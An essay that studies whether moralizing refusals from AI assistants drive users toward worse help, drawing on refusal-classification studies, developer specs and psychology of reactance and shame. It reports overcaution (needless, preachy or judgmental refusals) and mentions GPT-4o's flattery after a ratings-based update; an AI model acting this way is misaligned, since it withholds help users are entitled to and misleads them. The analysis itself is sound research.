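# Does moralizing refusal language drive users toward worse sources of help?

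## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to decline some requests, mainly those that could help someone commit a crime or come to harm. When an assistant declines, it may also tell the user that the request was wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), who classified refusals from 16 AI models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, warn that moral disapproval may leave users feeling shamed or provoked and so defeat the purpose of refusing. This worry leads to a stronger claim, that people who feel judged will hide their situation, give up on getting help, or take the question somewhere more dangerous. The claim matters most for subjects that people already find hard to raise, such as drug use and self-harm.

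A person who has had four drinks and cannot sleep asks an assistant whether it is safe to take their usual dose of lorazepam, a benzodiazepine sedative, now. Drinking within a few hours of using a benzodiazepine can make it hard to breathe and can kill, according to CDC's *Drinking Alcohol While Using Other Drugs Can Be Deadly*. Partnership to End Addiction's *Mixing Alcohol and Benzodiazepines* explains that even small amounts of alcohol can strengthen the drug. An assistant may still decline to say whether this person can safely take the dose. In the October edition of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asks them to inform users on medical matters and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals.

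Here are four replies the person might get.

| Kind of reply | Sample wording | Useful content | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moralizing refusal | "I can't help with that. Mixing drink and pills is irresponsible, and you should ask yourself why you are doing it." | None | Condemns |
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | None | Flat |
| Non-judgmental refusal with safety advice | "I can't rule on whether that dose is safe for you. Please leave it tonight, because with alcohol it can slow your breathing, and ask a pharmacist tomorrow. If you have already taken it and feel very drowsy or short of breath, call an ambulance." | High | Concerned |
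| Partial compliance | "Alcohol and sedatives strengthen each other's effects. The risk depends on the drug, the dose and the amount of alcohol." | Some | Neutral |

A refusal is a reply in which an assistant does not deliver what the user asked for. A bare refusal gives no reason and offers nothing else. A moralizing refusal presents the request, or the person making it, as morally wrong. Partial compliance gives general information on the subject but withholds details the user could act on.

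The categories are less distinct than they look in the table. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of how 480 people reacted to different kinds of refusal, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) count partial compliance as a refusal. Li and colleagues reserve "partial compliance" for a reply that delivers a recognizable part of what was requested, so they might well classify the vague answer about sedatives as non-compliance. A strict coder could also object that the advice to leave the tablet alone tonight half answers the question. Counts of "refusals" from different papers should therefore be compared with some care.

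A warning is also different from a moral judgment. Li and colleagues record a "negative stance" only when a reply explicitly presents the request or its intent as wrong, for instance inappropriate or unethical. Naming the kind of content does not count. By that rule, "it can slow your breathing" is a warning and "irresponsible" is a judgment, though both discourage the same act.

### Refusal, content and tone

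People who argue about preachy assistants tend to conflate three things that can vary separately: whether the assistant refuses, how much useful content it still gives, and its tone. In the sedative case, the refusal with safety advice gives the user more to act on than the partial compliance does. An assistant could also scold the user while giving a complete and accurate answer. OpenAI treats tone separately when it tells its models to refuse help with illicit acts "without being judgmental, condescending, or shaming the user for asking".

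Moralizing refusals often offer no help either, which makes the question hard to study because a user who leaves may be reacting to the lecture or to the lack of help. Refusals put people off even without moral content. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate an AI system's replies to factual questions. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognized the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The refusals either gave no reason or cited a lack of reliable information, and none reproached the user.

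Behaviour in real conversations supports the same conclusion. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the fact that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical prompts. In 7 of the 13 comparisons with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev's method cannot separate the effect of refusing from the effect of the refusal's wording.

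Comparing a moralizing refusal with a full answer will overstate the effect of moralizing, because the refusal also withholds help. Even comparisons among milder replies can mislead. Zheng and colleagues found that partial compliance cut negative perceptions by more than half relative to flat refusal, but the partial replies also contained more information and omitted the explicit "no", so the drop can't be attributed to tone. Isolating tone requires comparing a moralizing refusal with one that has the same content but no judgment.

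### Five links

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. The user notices that the reply passes judgment.
2. The judgment causes shame, anger or distrust.
3. The user hides facts or leaves.
4. The user reaches another source.
5. That source is worse.

The full harm occurs only if a user passes through all five links. If half of the users who reached each link passed through it, about 3% would reach the end, so the claim could be true of some people even if the full harm is rare.

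The claim assumes that users notice the moralizing, but some may not. Someone in a hurry may read "I can't" and skip the rest, so moral language could be common in refusals and still not affect them. Users can also feel judged by a refusal that doesn't moralize. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States and interviewed 16, a mix of people who use AI for mental health support and mental health professionals. One user recalled feeling shame both when the assistant called a subject inappropriate and when it said only that it could not talk about something. If people hear blame in a plain "no", removing the moralizing will help less than its critics expect.

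The emotional step draws on two ideas from psychology, stigma and reactance. Stigma is disapproval attached to a condition or behaviour. Other people can enact it, and a person can anticipate it or internalize it as shame. Reactance is the motive to restore a freedom that one feels is being taken away, often by doing the forbidden thing. A user who gives no weight to a machine's opinion would feel neither, and the chain would end there. But knowing that it is a machine does not always prevent these reactions. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed understood that safety rules lay behind a refusal and still felt "kind of betrayed". Another mentioned that alcohol now made him more tired than when he was young. After getting a suggestion to see a doctor, he began to wonder what would happen to the information he had given. These interviews are evidence that such reactions occur, but with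 only six users they cannot show how often.

The later harm depends on whether the user keeps disclosing and seeking help. Disclosure means telling a possible helper the facts about oneself that the help depends on. Help-seeking is any attempt to get information, support or treatment for a problem. A judged user might do less of either, or might just rephrase the request. One of Kireyev's groups consisted of users who had sent risky prompts to GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model. In that group, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal retried or escalated the request. Many of these people may have been testing the system, so the figure should not be used to predict what someone with a box of lorazepam would do.

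A user who stays with the assistant and rephrases the question can still be harmed, because the new version may leave out information the assistant needs. Suppose the person omits the four drinks and asks only for the usual adult dose of lorazepam. The assistant may then give an answer that is correct for a sober patient but dangerous for this one.

Users who leave may turn to one of several other sources or to none. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study that compared conversation transcripts with participants' own accounts of the outcome, describes the choice after an inadequate reply as abandoning the task, switching tools, or spending more turns trying to repair it. One participant gave up on a long coding session because it had become too much work. Such everyday failures provide little evidence about shame, but they do show that a user can leave without going to another source. The useful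 quantity here is the diversion share, the fraction of people leaving one source who go to a given other source. Kireyev's logs record that a conversation stopped but not where the user went next.

If the person doesn't turn to another source after a refusal, that can be good or bad. The person may put the box back in the cupboard, in which case the refusal has worked, and if the disapproval tipped the decision, it worked because of the moralizing. Or the person may stop asking and guess. The five-link chain leaves out guessing because it doesn't involve a worse source, but it is one of the harms people have in mind when they say that judgment stops users from seeking help.

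A user who turns elsewhere after a refusal may also find better help. A pharmacist or an emergency doctor would serve the sedative user better than most assistants. One of the users in Tang and colleagues' interviews was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek assistance, but later decided that it had been right; he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center. Another moved from ChatGPT to Gemini and got some guidance there, though less than she had wanted. We can't tell from the interview whether Gemini was a better or worse source for her, since that depends on what it told her.

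### Worse than what?

A worse source is one that leaves this user at higher risk of harm than the assistant's best safe reply would have. If we compared sources with the assistant's actual reply instead, almost any source would look better. Even a stranger on a drug forum who writes "don't, it can stop your breathing" is more helpful than a lecture with no information in it. Turning to the forum would then count as a gain, and the assistant's failure to help would not be counted. Comparing sources with full compliance would create a different problem, because we would blame the refusal for withholding things that the assistant had good reason to withhold.

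Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the middle standard a usable form. They describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as its safety policy allows. Each reply to a safety-related prompt receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

Dangerous instructions earn nothing however helpful they are, because *s* is 0. A bare refusal can be perfectly safe, with *s* equal to 1, and still earn little because *h* is low. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a safer alternative or a clear reason for declining. The best safe reply is the one with the highest *h* among those with *s* equal to 1. For the sedative user, it would look much like the refusal with safety advice, perhaps with a plainer "no, don't take it". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's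 statement of how its AI model Claude should behave, also says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

This standard is so demanding that many ordinary sources will fall short of it, and a careless reader could blame moralizing for the whole shortfall. Tone is responsible only for the extra users whom the judgment drives away or silences, compared with a neutral refusal of the same content. Moralizing can therefore do the most damage in replies that also contain useful help, because a user who leaves early might miss, for example, the line about calling an ambulance.

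For some requests, the best safe reply is curt. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to multiply a dangerous pathogen from a tiny sample, where its ideal answer is a one-line refusal. The claim about worse sources has little bearing on such requests. It applies most naturally when the user's own safety is at stake and the assistant can say something safe and useful.

### Evidence from human services

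Few studies follow people after an assistant refuses to help them. Most of the evidence on how judgment affects people seeking help comes from clinics, counselling rooms and drug services, where two traditions centre on avoiding condemnation. Harm reduction covers services and advice that make a risky behaviour less dangerous without requiring the person to stop. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for change and avoids confrontation.

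Applying findings from these settings to AI assistants takes care, because some differences could make moralizing less likely to drive people away and others more likely. A doctor's disapproval can end up in a medical record, and the patient may have to see the same doctor next month. An assistant's user can close the window and open another, which probably makes the judgment matter less but also makes leaving easier. Expectations also differ. One user Tang and colleagues interviewed found it easier to be honest with a model because he did not have to think about anyone's opinion of him, and criticism from a model might hurt more because it is unexpected.

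Human helpers can also repair the damage. A professional in the same study said that after she had to escalate a suicide risk, some clients felt she had broken their trust and decided to tell her nothing more. She could hope to regain their trust over later sessions, but doubted that an AI could do the same. If she is right, people will stay silent for longer after a bad exchange with an assistant than studies of human services suggest.

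## How often do AI assistants moralize when they refuse?

Most AI models refuse plainly harmful requests, and most of their refusals also tell the user that the request is wrong. The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who sent 200 harmful prompts to 12 models. They also sent the prompts to four of those models in a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. They then classified all 3,200 replies from the 16 versions.

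The prompts include 132 from SORRY-Bench, a test set of unsafe requests, and 68 from logs of real chatbot conversations. They cover 14 kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate, defamation, self-harm and risky medical, legal or financial advice.

### Face and blame

Li and colleagues based their scheme on the linguistics of politeness. A central idea in that field is "face", which the sociologist Erving Goffman used to mean the self-image people try to maintain in front of others. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson later divided it into positive face, the wish to be valued, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A face threat is any utterance that endangers either. A refusal endangers both because it rebuffs the person asking and blocks what they wanted to do.

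People usually soften a refusal. A neighbour who won't lend you her car might apologize and mention that the brakes are bad, losing a little face to protect yours. If she says you can't be trusted with a car, only you lose face.

The reason for a refusal also places the blame. "I don't know how" puts it on the speaker, "my boss won't let me" on someone else, and "that would be wrong" on the person who asked. The scheme therefore records the reason separately from the rest of the wording, in three layers:

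1. Action: did the model deliver what the user asked for?
2. Reason: what main ground did it give for refusing, if any?
3. Wording: how direct was the refusal, and what came with it?

The wording layer is mostly a checklist of features that can occur together, such as an apology, empathy, alternative help, or a negative stance toward the request.

Two authors coded 100 replies by hand. They agreed on every action and every reason, and their average agreement on wording was 0.95 on a scale (Cohen's kappa) where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.5 then classified the full set. It matched the human labels 95% of the time on the action, 94% on the reason and 91% on negative stance. It did worse on "normative suggestion", where a reply recommends some other course as morally better than the one the user wanted. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 6 of the 20 normative suggestions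 that the humans had marked, so counts of these are rough. Because the two human coders knew the rules very well, their agreement is weak evidence that an ordinary reader would hear a judgment in the same places.

### What the models did

The models refused in their own words 77% of the time, which gave 2,461 refusals. They complied fully or partly in 21% of cases. In most of the rest, a safety filter blocked the reply and the user would have seen no message from the model at all. The refusals gave these reasons:

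| Reason | Share of refusals | Example from the coding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics-based | 70% | "Promoting violence is unsafe and unethical." |
| Bare (no reason) | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| Policy-based | 6% | "My guidelines won't allow me to discuss that." |
| Capacity-based | 1% | "I do not have sufficient information to answer this question." |

The ethics-based category includes any appeal to harm or illegality, however brief, so the 70% is not a rate of lecturing. In one worked example the researchers gave to GPT-5.5, a user asks about a method of suicide. The assistant replies that it can't explain how to harm oneself and suggests a friend, a professional or a helpline. The researchers coded this reply as ethics-based but found no negative stance in it.

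Negative stance is the better measure of moralizing. Li and colleagues report its rate for each model, and the average weighted by each model's number of refusals is about 62%. Even this measure is broad, because it counts replies that call the request "harmful" or "illegal", which some users would take as a warning.

| Model | Ethics-based reason | Negative stance | Apology | Gave other help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
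| GPT-4o | 8% | 4% | 94% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 55% | 40% | 66% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87% | 61% | 4% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 89% | 88% | 40% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 78% | 0% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 82% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 91% | 4% | 67% |
| Grok 4.20 | 77% | 78% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 11% | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 72% | 61% | 45% |

GPT-4o and the Llama models, which are older than the rest, mostly refused with a stock line such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request," which leaves little room for moralizing. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited its own rules in 21% of its refusals, more often than any other model, but it also had the highest rate of negative stance toward the user.

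OpenAI's models changed the most, and their refusals became both more useful and more judgmental. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the share of refusals that offered substantive alternative help rose from 7% to 66%, and the share that expressed a negative stance rose from 4% to 55%.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, and those from early 2026 in 0–4%. Li and colleagues worry that no other form of warmth has replaced the apologies. But an apology doesn't guarantee a neutral tone. Claude Opus 3, one of the apologetic models of 2024, was already strongly evaluative, and Qwen3-32B both apologizes and condemns in most of its refusals.

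*'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'* (Zappavigna, 2025) describes the same pairing, based on a close analysis of the language of chatbot refusals. The analysis draws on appraisal theory, a framework for studying how wording conveys approval and disapproval. The refusals tend to open apologetically and then advise users about what is "important" and "not appropriate". On this account, the moralizing is often unrequested advice about values, which may be why some people find it irritating even when it doesn't accuse them of anything.

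AI assistants seem more likely to take a moral stance on questions that moderation software rates as risky than on those that are merely controversial. In *LLMs and the generation of "moderate speech"*, de Keulenaar (2024) put 250 questions from Reddit forums to eight models of the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families. Questions with a high "risk" score tended to draw a normative refusal or an argument against the question. Merely controversial questions got an inconsistent mix of diplomatic, academic and sympathetic answers. These models are now old, so current ones may behave differently.

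### Self-harm, and concern that judges

Li and colleagues found that refusals in the suicide and self-harm category had the most empathy, the most apologies and the lowest rate of negative stance, though that rate was still around 40%. They contrast this with clinical guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, under which staff should be non-judgmental with people who self-harm, and note that such people may already be ashamed.

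The figure is based on 15 prompts and roughly 220 refusals, and some of the language it counts may be fairly mild. One example the researchers marked as negative stance calls self-harm "a destructive behavior" and warns of physical harm and distress. A nurse might say something similar. Whether it hurts the reader probably depends on who they are and on what comes next.

The measure can also miss judgment that is expressed as concern. Models expressed solidarity or empathy in 23% of their refusals about sex crimes, compared with 8% for hate. Some of these replies treated the request as a symptom of a psychological problem. When asked where to stab someone to paralyze them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. When asked for chatrooms that share child abuse images, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the number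 of a confidential helpline for people struggling with attraction to children.

Li and colleagues argue that such replies can be as face-threatening as open criticism because they imply that the user is ill or morally deficient. A crime novelist who asked about the knife would have some reason to be offended. But some people who send these requests do have the urges in question, and for them the helpline may be the most valuable part of the reply. The first reply also offers the helpline with an "if", so everyone else can ignore it. The insult is clearer when a model assumes distress that the user never mentioned.

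OpenAI has acknowledged a milder form of this in everyday conversation. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), its announcement of a new ChatGPT model, says the previous model could make unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions. When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the older model began by saying "you're not broken", though the user had not suggested they were.

### From harmful prompts to ordinary users

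The 62% figure covers refusals of requests that the researchers selected for being harmful, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users get moralizing replies. That also depends on how often assistants refuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) found refusal rates between 1.2% and 3.9% when models were asked to repeat Wikipedia text on more than 400 social issues. Repeating an encyclopedia is a much safer task than advising someone about their own drug use, so the refusal rate for personal questions could well be higher.

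In the harmful set, the category closest to the example of the person with the lorazepam is specialized advice, which includes medical advice. Its refusal rate was 47%, the lowest of the 14 categories, but the rate varied widely between models, with GPT-4o refusing 20% of the prompts and Llama 3.1 70B refusing 80%. The category has only ten prompts, all from the test set and all chosen as unsafe. A message from a worried person who mentions four drinks and a usual dose reads quite differently from a test prompt, and might get a kinder answer or no refusal.

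The choice of harmful prompts seems to matter little. When Li and colleagues repeated the exercise on 13 of the models with 262 prompts, nearly half of them new, the rates for the wording features changed by an average of only 3.4 percentage points. The more serious limit is that the researchers did not show the refusals to users, so they could not test for shame, distrust or attempts to argue. Their counts are therefore not evidence that moralizing drives people away.

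### What developers say they want

The two companies that publish the most on this subject both discourage preaching in their written rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, under which refusals should typically take one sentence and "should never be preachy". That wording is even blunter than the October 2025 rule against shaming users.

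The principle also covers requests that the assistant grants. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. A good reply provides the plan without first raising ethical questions about selling tobacco, which would violate the spec.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists the faults of an overcautious assistant, and the essay *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* reproduces the list. The faults include an assistant that "lectures or moralizes about topics when the person hasn't asked for ethical guidance", needlessly assumes bad intent, or uses wording that is "unnecessarily preachy or sanctimonious or paternalistic".

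Anthropic also publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it adds to conversations in its own apps. In one of these, Anthropic told an older Claude model not to say why it was declining a request or what the request could lead to, "since this comes across as preachy and annoying". It also told the model to offer an alternative if it could, and otherwise to keep its response to a sentence or two.

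In March 2026, OpenAI acknowledged user feedback that GPT-5.2 Instant could seem "overly cautious or preachy", and said that GPT-5.3 Instant would have fewer needless refusals and fewer "moralizing preambles". In its example, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant starts with a long explanation of what it can't do, because the calculation might make a weapon more effective, while GPT-5.3 Instant asks for the arrow's weight. The older model's preamble is more defensive than moral, which suggests that many complaints about "preachy" assistants are about plain caution.

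The announcement is about questions that a model can safely answer. It includes no figures for moralizing and no commitment to gentler wording when a refusal is warranted, so it is consistent with the 61% negative-stance rate that Li and colleagues measured in GPT-5.3's refusals. They did not test GPT-5.2, so their data can't show whether the update changed anything.

### Why practice departs from the rules

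Part of the difference may be intended. Anthropic objects to *unnecessarily* preachy wording, and a company could reasonably think it necessary to condemn a request for child abuse images. OpenAI has less of an excuse, because its rule against judgmental refusals specifically covers illicit requests.

OpenAI gives four general reasons why its models depart from the spec. Training can lag behind changes to the text, it can accidentally teach behaviour that the spec forbids, it can't cover every situation that arises in use, and what a model learns in one situation may carry over to others in unintended ways. Ahmed and colleagues recount a well-known case of accidental teaching, in which an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, against the spec, after OpenAI added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

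Anthropic likewise admits that Claude may fall short of its constitution, and gives a hypothetical example of how a narrow rule could harm a model's wider behavior. A model required to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the person, might come to put protecting itself ahead of the user's needs. All these mechanisms could produce moralizing, but neither company traces preachy refusals to a particular one.

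The other explanations are inferences. Perhaps the most plausible is that developers now want refusals to be informative. OpenAI's current training method rewards refusals that give a clear reason, and when a request is harmful, the obvious reason is a moral one. The jump in negative stance between GPT-4o and GPT-5 fits this explanation, though much else changed between those models. The reward models used in training may also score some styles of refusal higher than others. Longer deliberation looks like a poor explanation, because switching on the reasoning mode changed the wording features by only 2 percentage points on average, with no consistent direction across models.

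Tests by Ahmed and colleagues fit the idea that length is part of the problem. They wrote prompts to test each rule in OpenAI's spec and had AI judges grade the replies of 16 models. On the refusal-style rule, the GPT models of the time did well with short, flat replies, and most other models did poorly. Claude models followed the spec better overall than OpenAI's own models, but failed this rule because their refusals were long and included commentary that could seem judgmental.

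How much a model moralizes may also depend on where people use it. Li and colleagues reached the models through a service for programmers, where the system prompts of consumer apps do not normally apply. If Anthropic's instruction against explaining refusals worked, people using its app at the time would have seen less preaching than a test of the same model through that service would suggest. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading such prompts as lists of things a model used to do before its developer told it to stop. On that reading, the line about sounding "preachy and annoying" is a sign that Claude's refusals once did. The drawback of the instruction is that a model with no alternative to offer can only refuse without saying why.

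## What does being judged do to a person's willingness to listen and to change?

Telling people off can make them angry with the speaker or ashamed of themselves, and either reaction could stop them from taking good advice. Psychologists have studied the anger mostly in experiments on health messages, and the shame mostly in people with drinking or drug problems. But disapproval may sometimes help people change, since smoking became much rarer in many countries as it became less acceptable.

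### How reactance works

The theory of reactance comes from the social psychologist Jack Brehm, who proposed it in 1966. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, break his theory into four steps:

1. A person believes they are free to do something.
2. Something threatens or removes that freedom.
3. The person feels reactance, an urge to restore the freedom.
4. The person acts on the urge.

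Reynolds-Tylus (2019) points out in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that people can't lose a freedom they never thought they had. Someone who never expected a chatbot to rule on a sedative dose should therefore feel little reactance when it declines, while someone who feels entitled to the answer should feel more, even if the refusal is polite. Moralizing also puts pressure on the person's freedom to decide what to do about the drink and the pills, so in Brehm's terms a moralizing refusal threatens two freedoms where a bare refusal threatens one.

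The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of American college students who drank more after a rise in the drinking age from 18 to 21 made them underage. They also describe an experiment in which students drank more after reading forceful anti-drinking messages than after mild ones. Researchers call this a boomerang effect.

People may also respond less directly, by coming to like the forbidden thing more, watching their friends do it, denying that there is a problem, or disparaging whoever raised it. A user rebuked by an AI assistant would probably find it easiest to dismiss the assistant as useless and ignore any safety advice that came with the rebuke.

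Brehm did not think anyone could measure reactance directly, so for decades researchers inferred it from what people did. Reynolds-Tylus complains that it became too common to blame reactance whenever a message failed. Blaming preachy chatbots for every abandoned conversation risks the same mistake.

James Dillard and Lijiang Shen found a way to measure it in 2005. In two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking, people read a message that threatened their freedom either strongly or weakly. Participants then rated how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated they felt, and wrote down what they had been thinking. Coders counted the thoughts that argued against the message.

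Dillard and Shen compared four accounts of reactance: only counter-arguing, only anger, both with separate effects, or both so closely entwined that their effects can't be told apart. The entwined account fitted best on both topics, with anger and counter-arguing contributing about equally. Stephen Rains's 2013 meta-analysis of 20 studies and 4,942 people reached the same conclusion. If that conclusion is right, an irritated reader is usually also thinking of reasons why the advice doesn't apply.

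### How large the effect is

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) is a more recent meta-analysis, which combines 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024. It gives these average correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Relationship | Correlation | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Forceful language and anger | 0.21 | 28 |
| Forceful language and negative thoughts | 0.17 | 25 |
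| Forceful language and reactance overall | 0.20 | 53 |
| Anger and persuasion | −0.23 | 42 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −0.18 | 39 |

A correlation of 0.20 is modest. If we picked one reader of a forceful message and one reader of a mild message at random, the first would show more reactance about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The effect on persuasion is smaller still, because it depends on two weak relationships. Multiplying the figures for anger (0.21 × −0.23) gives about −0.05, which would be hard to detect in a single experiment. The true effect may be even smaller, because anger may not cause all of the correlation between anger and persuasion. People who already disagree with a message are likely to be both angrier and harder to persuade.

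However, results varied widely across the 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, that Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) combined in *Words that trigger*. Petrova (2026) reports in a news account of the research, *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, that the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. Toning down one "must" may therefore achieve little if the rest of the message still sounds bossy.

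Reactance also occurs outside the laboratory. In *Persuasive messages, social norms, and reactance*, Dillard, Tian and colleagues studied a university's campaign to get students to wear masks during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that it provoked some reactance among the 681 people in the study.

Most of these experiments test commands, comparing words like "must" with words like "could" or "consider". A command such as "You must not take that tablet tonight" is forceful but condemns nobody, so it differs from a moral judgment such as "mixing drink and pills is irresponsible". The averages are therefore only a rough guide to the effects of moralizing.

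Kim, Levine and Allen (2017) compared messages that threatened the reader's freedom, made a poor argument or insulted the reader personally. All three produced the same mixture of anger and negative thoughts. The threat and the poor argument left people unpersuaded, but the insult pushed them away from the position the message argued for. This is a single experiment, and assistants seldom insult people so openly. Still, it suggests that a personal attack can do more damage than a threat to someone's freedom. Poor arguments also provoked anger, so a weak moral reason for a refusal might annoy people simply by being weak.

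State of mind also seems to matter. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which people reacted most strongly to a controlling message when they felt safe and certain beforehand. People who felt uncertain reacted no worse to a controlling message than to a supportive one. A frightened person who doesn't know whether to take a tablet may therefore be less likely to resent a controlling reply than someone who feels sure of the answer and wants the assistant to confirm it, but the frightened person can still feel ashamed.

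### Shame and guilt

On the standard account, a person who feels shame thinks "I am a bad person", and a person who feels guilt thinks "I did a bad thing". *The relationship between impulsivity and shame and guilt proneness* suggests that people who feel shame tend to withdraw and avoid the subject because a flaw in their character seems fixed, while those who feel guilt tend to apologize or make repairs because a mistake can be corrected.

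*Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* disputes that shame necessarily leads to withdrawal. It also argues that people can be angry at whoever hurt their self-esteem without holding them morally responsible, which would help explain why people get angry at software.

The best-known evidence that shame makes things worse comes from newly sober drinkers. For *Nonverbal Displays of Shame Predict Relapse and Declining Health in Recovering Alcoholics*, Randles and Tracy recruited 105 people from Alcoholics Anonymous who had been sober for less than six and a half months. They filmed each person describing the last time they drank and felt bad about it, then coded slumped shoulders and a narrowed chest as signs of shame. They relied on posture because people often avoid admitting shame.

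About four months later, the researchers asked those who came back about their drinking. People who had looked more ashamed were more likely to have relapsed, and their relapses were worse. Time reported that each extra point on the posture scale went with 11 more drinks. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for health, personality and how dependent each person had been on alcohol.

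The study is weaker evidence than people take it to be. Only 46 of the 105 participants came back, and those who didn't may well have relapsed more often. Neither the shame nor the guilt that people reported in words predicted their drinking, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Shame About Past Alcoholism Predicts Relapse and Declining Health in Recovering Alcoholics*. The researchers take this as a sign that people report shame badly, but a sceptic could reply that slumped shoulders measure something other than shame. Most importantly, the participants were already ashamed and nobody in the study shamed them, so it can't show what would happen if a counsellor or a chatbot made someone feel ashamed.

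Other research on shame and substance use is mixed. In *Substance use and shame*, Luoma, Chwyl and Kaplan (2019) combined 14 samples and found no correlation (0.00) between shame and how much people used. Across 18 samples, they found a small correlation (0.16) between shame and the problems that substance use causes. Part of that correlation probably exists because such problems often make people ashamed.

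Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Luoma and colleagues report that shame did not reliably predict substance use over months or years but did predict more of it over hours or days, though in some cases shame seemed to protect people. A judgmental reply from an assistant would presumably have most of its effect within hours.

In *Examining the daily relationship between guilt, shame, and substance use among veterans* (2023), Aurora, LoSavio and colleagues prompted 40 American veterans with a self-injury disorder to report their feelings three times a day for 28 days. When veterans felt more ashamed than usual, they were more likely to drink, take drugs or misuse medication by the next report. The same was true of guilt, and veterans who felt more of one nearly always felt more of the other. Once the researchers accounted for how upset, afraid, sad and angry the veterans were, neither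 shame nor guilt predicted substance use.

*The shame spiral of addiction* (Batchelder, Glynn and colleagues, 2022) is a 15-month study of 110 gay, bisexual and other sexual-minority men with HIV who used methamphetamine. It found that men who began with more shame cut down on stimulants more slowly, and that guilt was also associated with more stimulant use. Some of the shame questions came close to asking whether the men felt judged, such as how often they felt that people laughed at them, or looked at them when anything went wrong.

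These two studies weaken the idea that guilt is healthy and shame is harmful, but they do less to weaken the worry about moralizing. If what matters is how bad a person feels in general, a lecture that makes a distressed user feel worse could still do harm, whether the feeling is guilt or shame.

A few studies have looked at deliberate shaming. Courts sometimes require drunk drivers to face people they have injured, or the families of people they have killed. Time reports that some studies found more reoffending after these meetings, although the effect may depend on the offender's age and gender and on how the meeting is run.

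Shame can also lead people to make amends. *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation?* (2015), a meta-analysis of 90 samples with 12,364 people, found that ashamed people were more inclined to improve themselves or help others when the failure could be repaired, by 0.47 of a standard deviation, and less inclined when repair was harder, by 0.34. In a comparison of 42 samples, shame and guilt were almost equally constructive when people could put things right, and guilt was more constructive only when they couldn't.

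The person with the lorazepam can still repair a great deal by leaving the tablet in the box, or by calling for help if they have swallowed it. In a moralizing refusal with no other content, the assistant points out a failure but offers no way to fix it, and shame seems to have its worst effects in that situation. If these findings carry over to assistants, the same rebuke would do less harm when followed by a clear next step. An experiment that tested moralizing only in refusals with no other content would then overstate its harm in refusals that include a next step.

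### When disapproval seems to work

People learn what is normal partly from what others disapprove of. Public health campaigners have used this against tobacco, in a strategy they call denormalization. Smoking bans, advertisements and other measures make smoking look like something most people don't do or like.

Some of the campaigns have good results. Farrelly, Duke and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, followed 5,185 young Americans during a national campaign by the Food and Drug Administration. Among those who had never smoked, exposure to the campaign was associated with lower odds of starting. Florida's "truth" campaign, launched in 1998 with a budget of $78 million, was particularly effective at reducing smoking among young people, according to *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use*.

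*The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* describes the advertisements from the national version of "truth", which began in 2000. They showed young risk-takers, the sort who might be open to smoking, presenting facts about how tobacco companies market cigarettes and obscure the health effects. The ads criticized the companies, and a teenager who wanted to rebel could do it by not smoking, so the success of campaigns like this is poor evidence that scolding smokers works.

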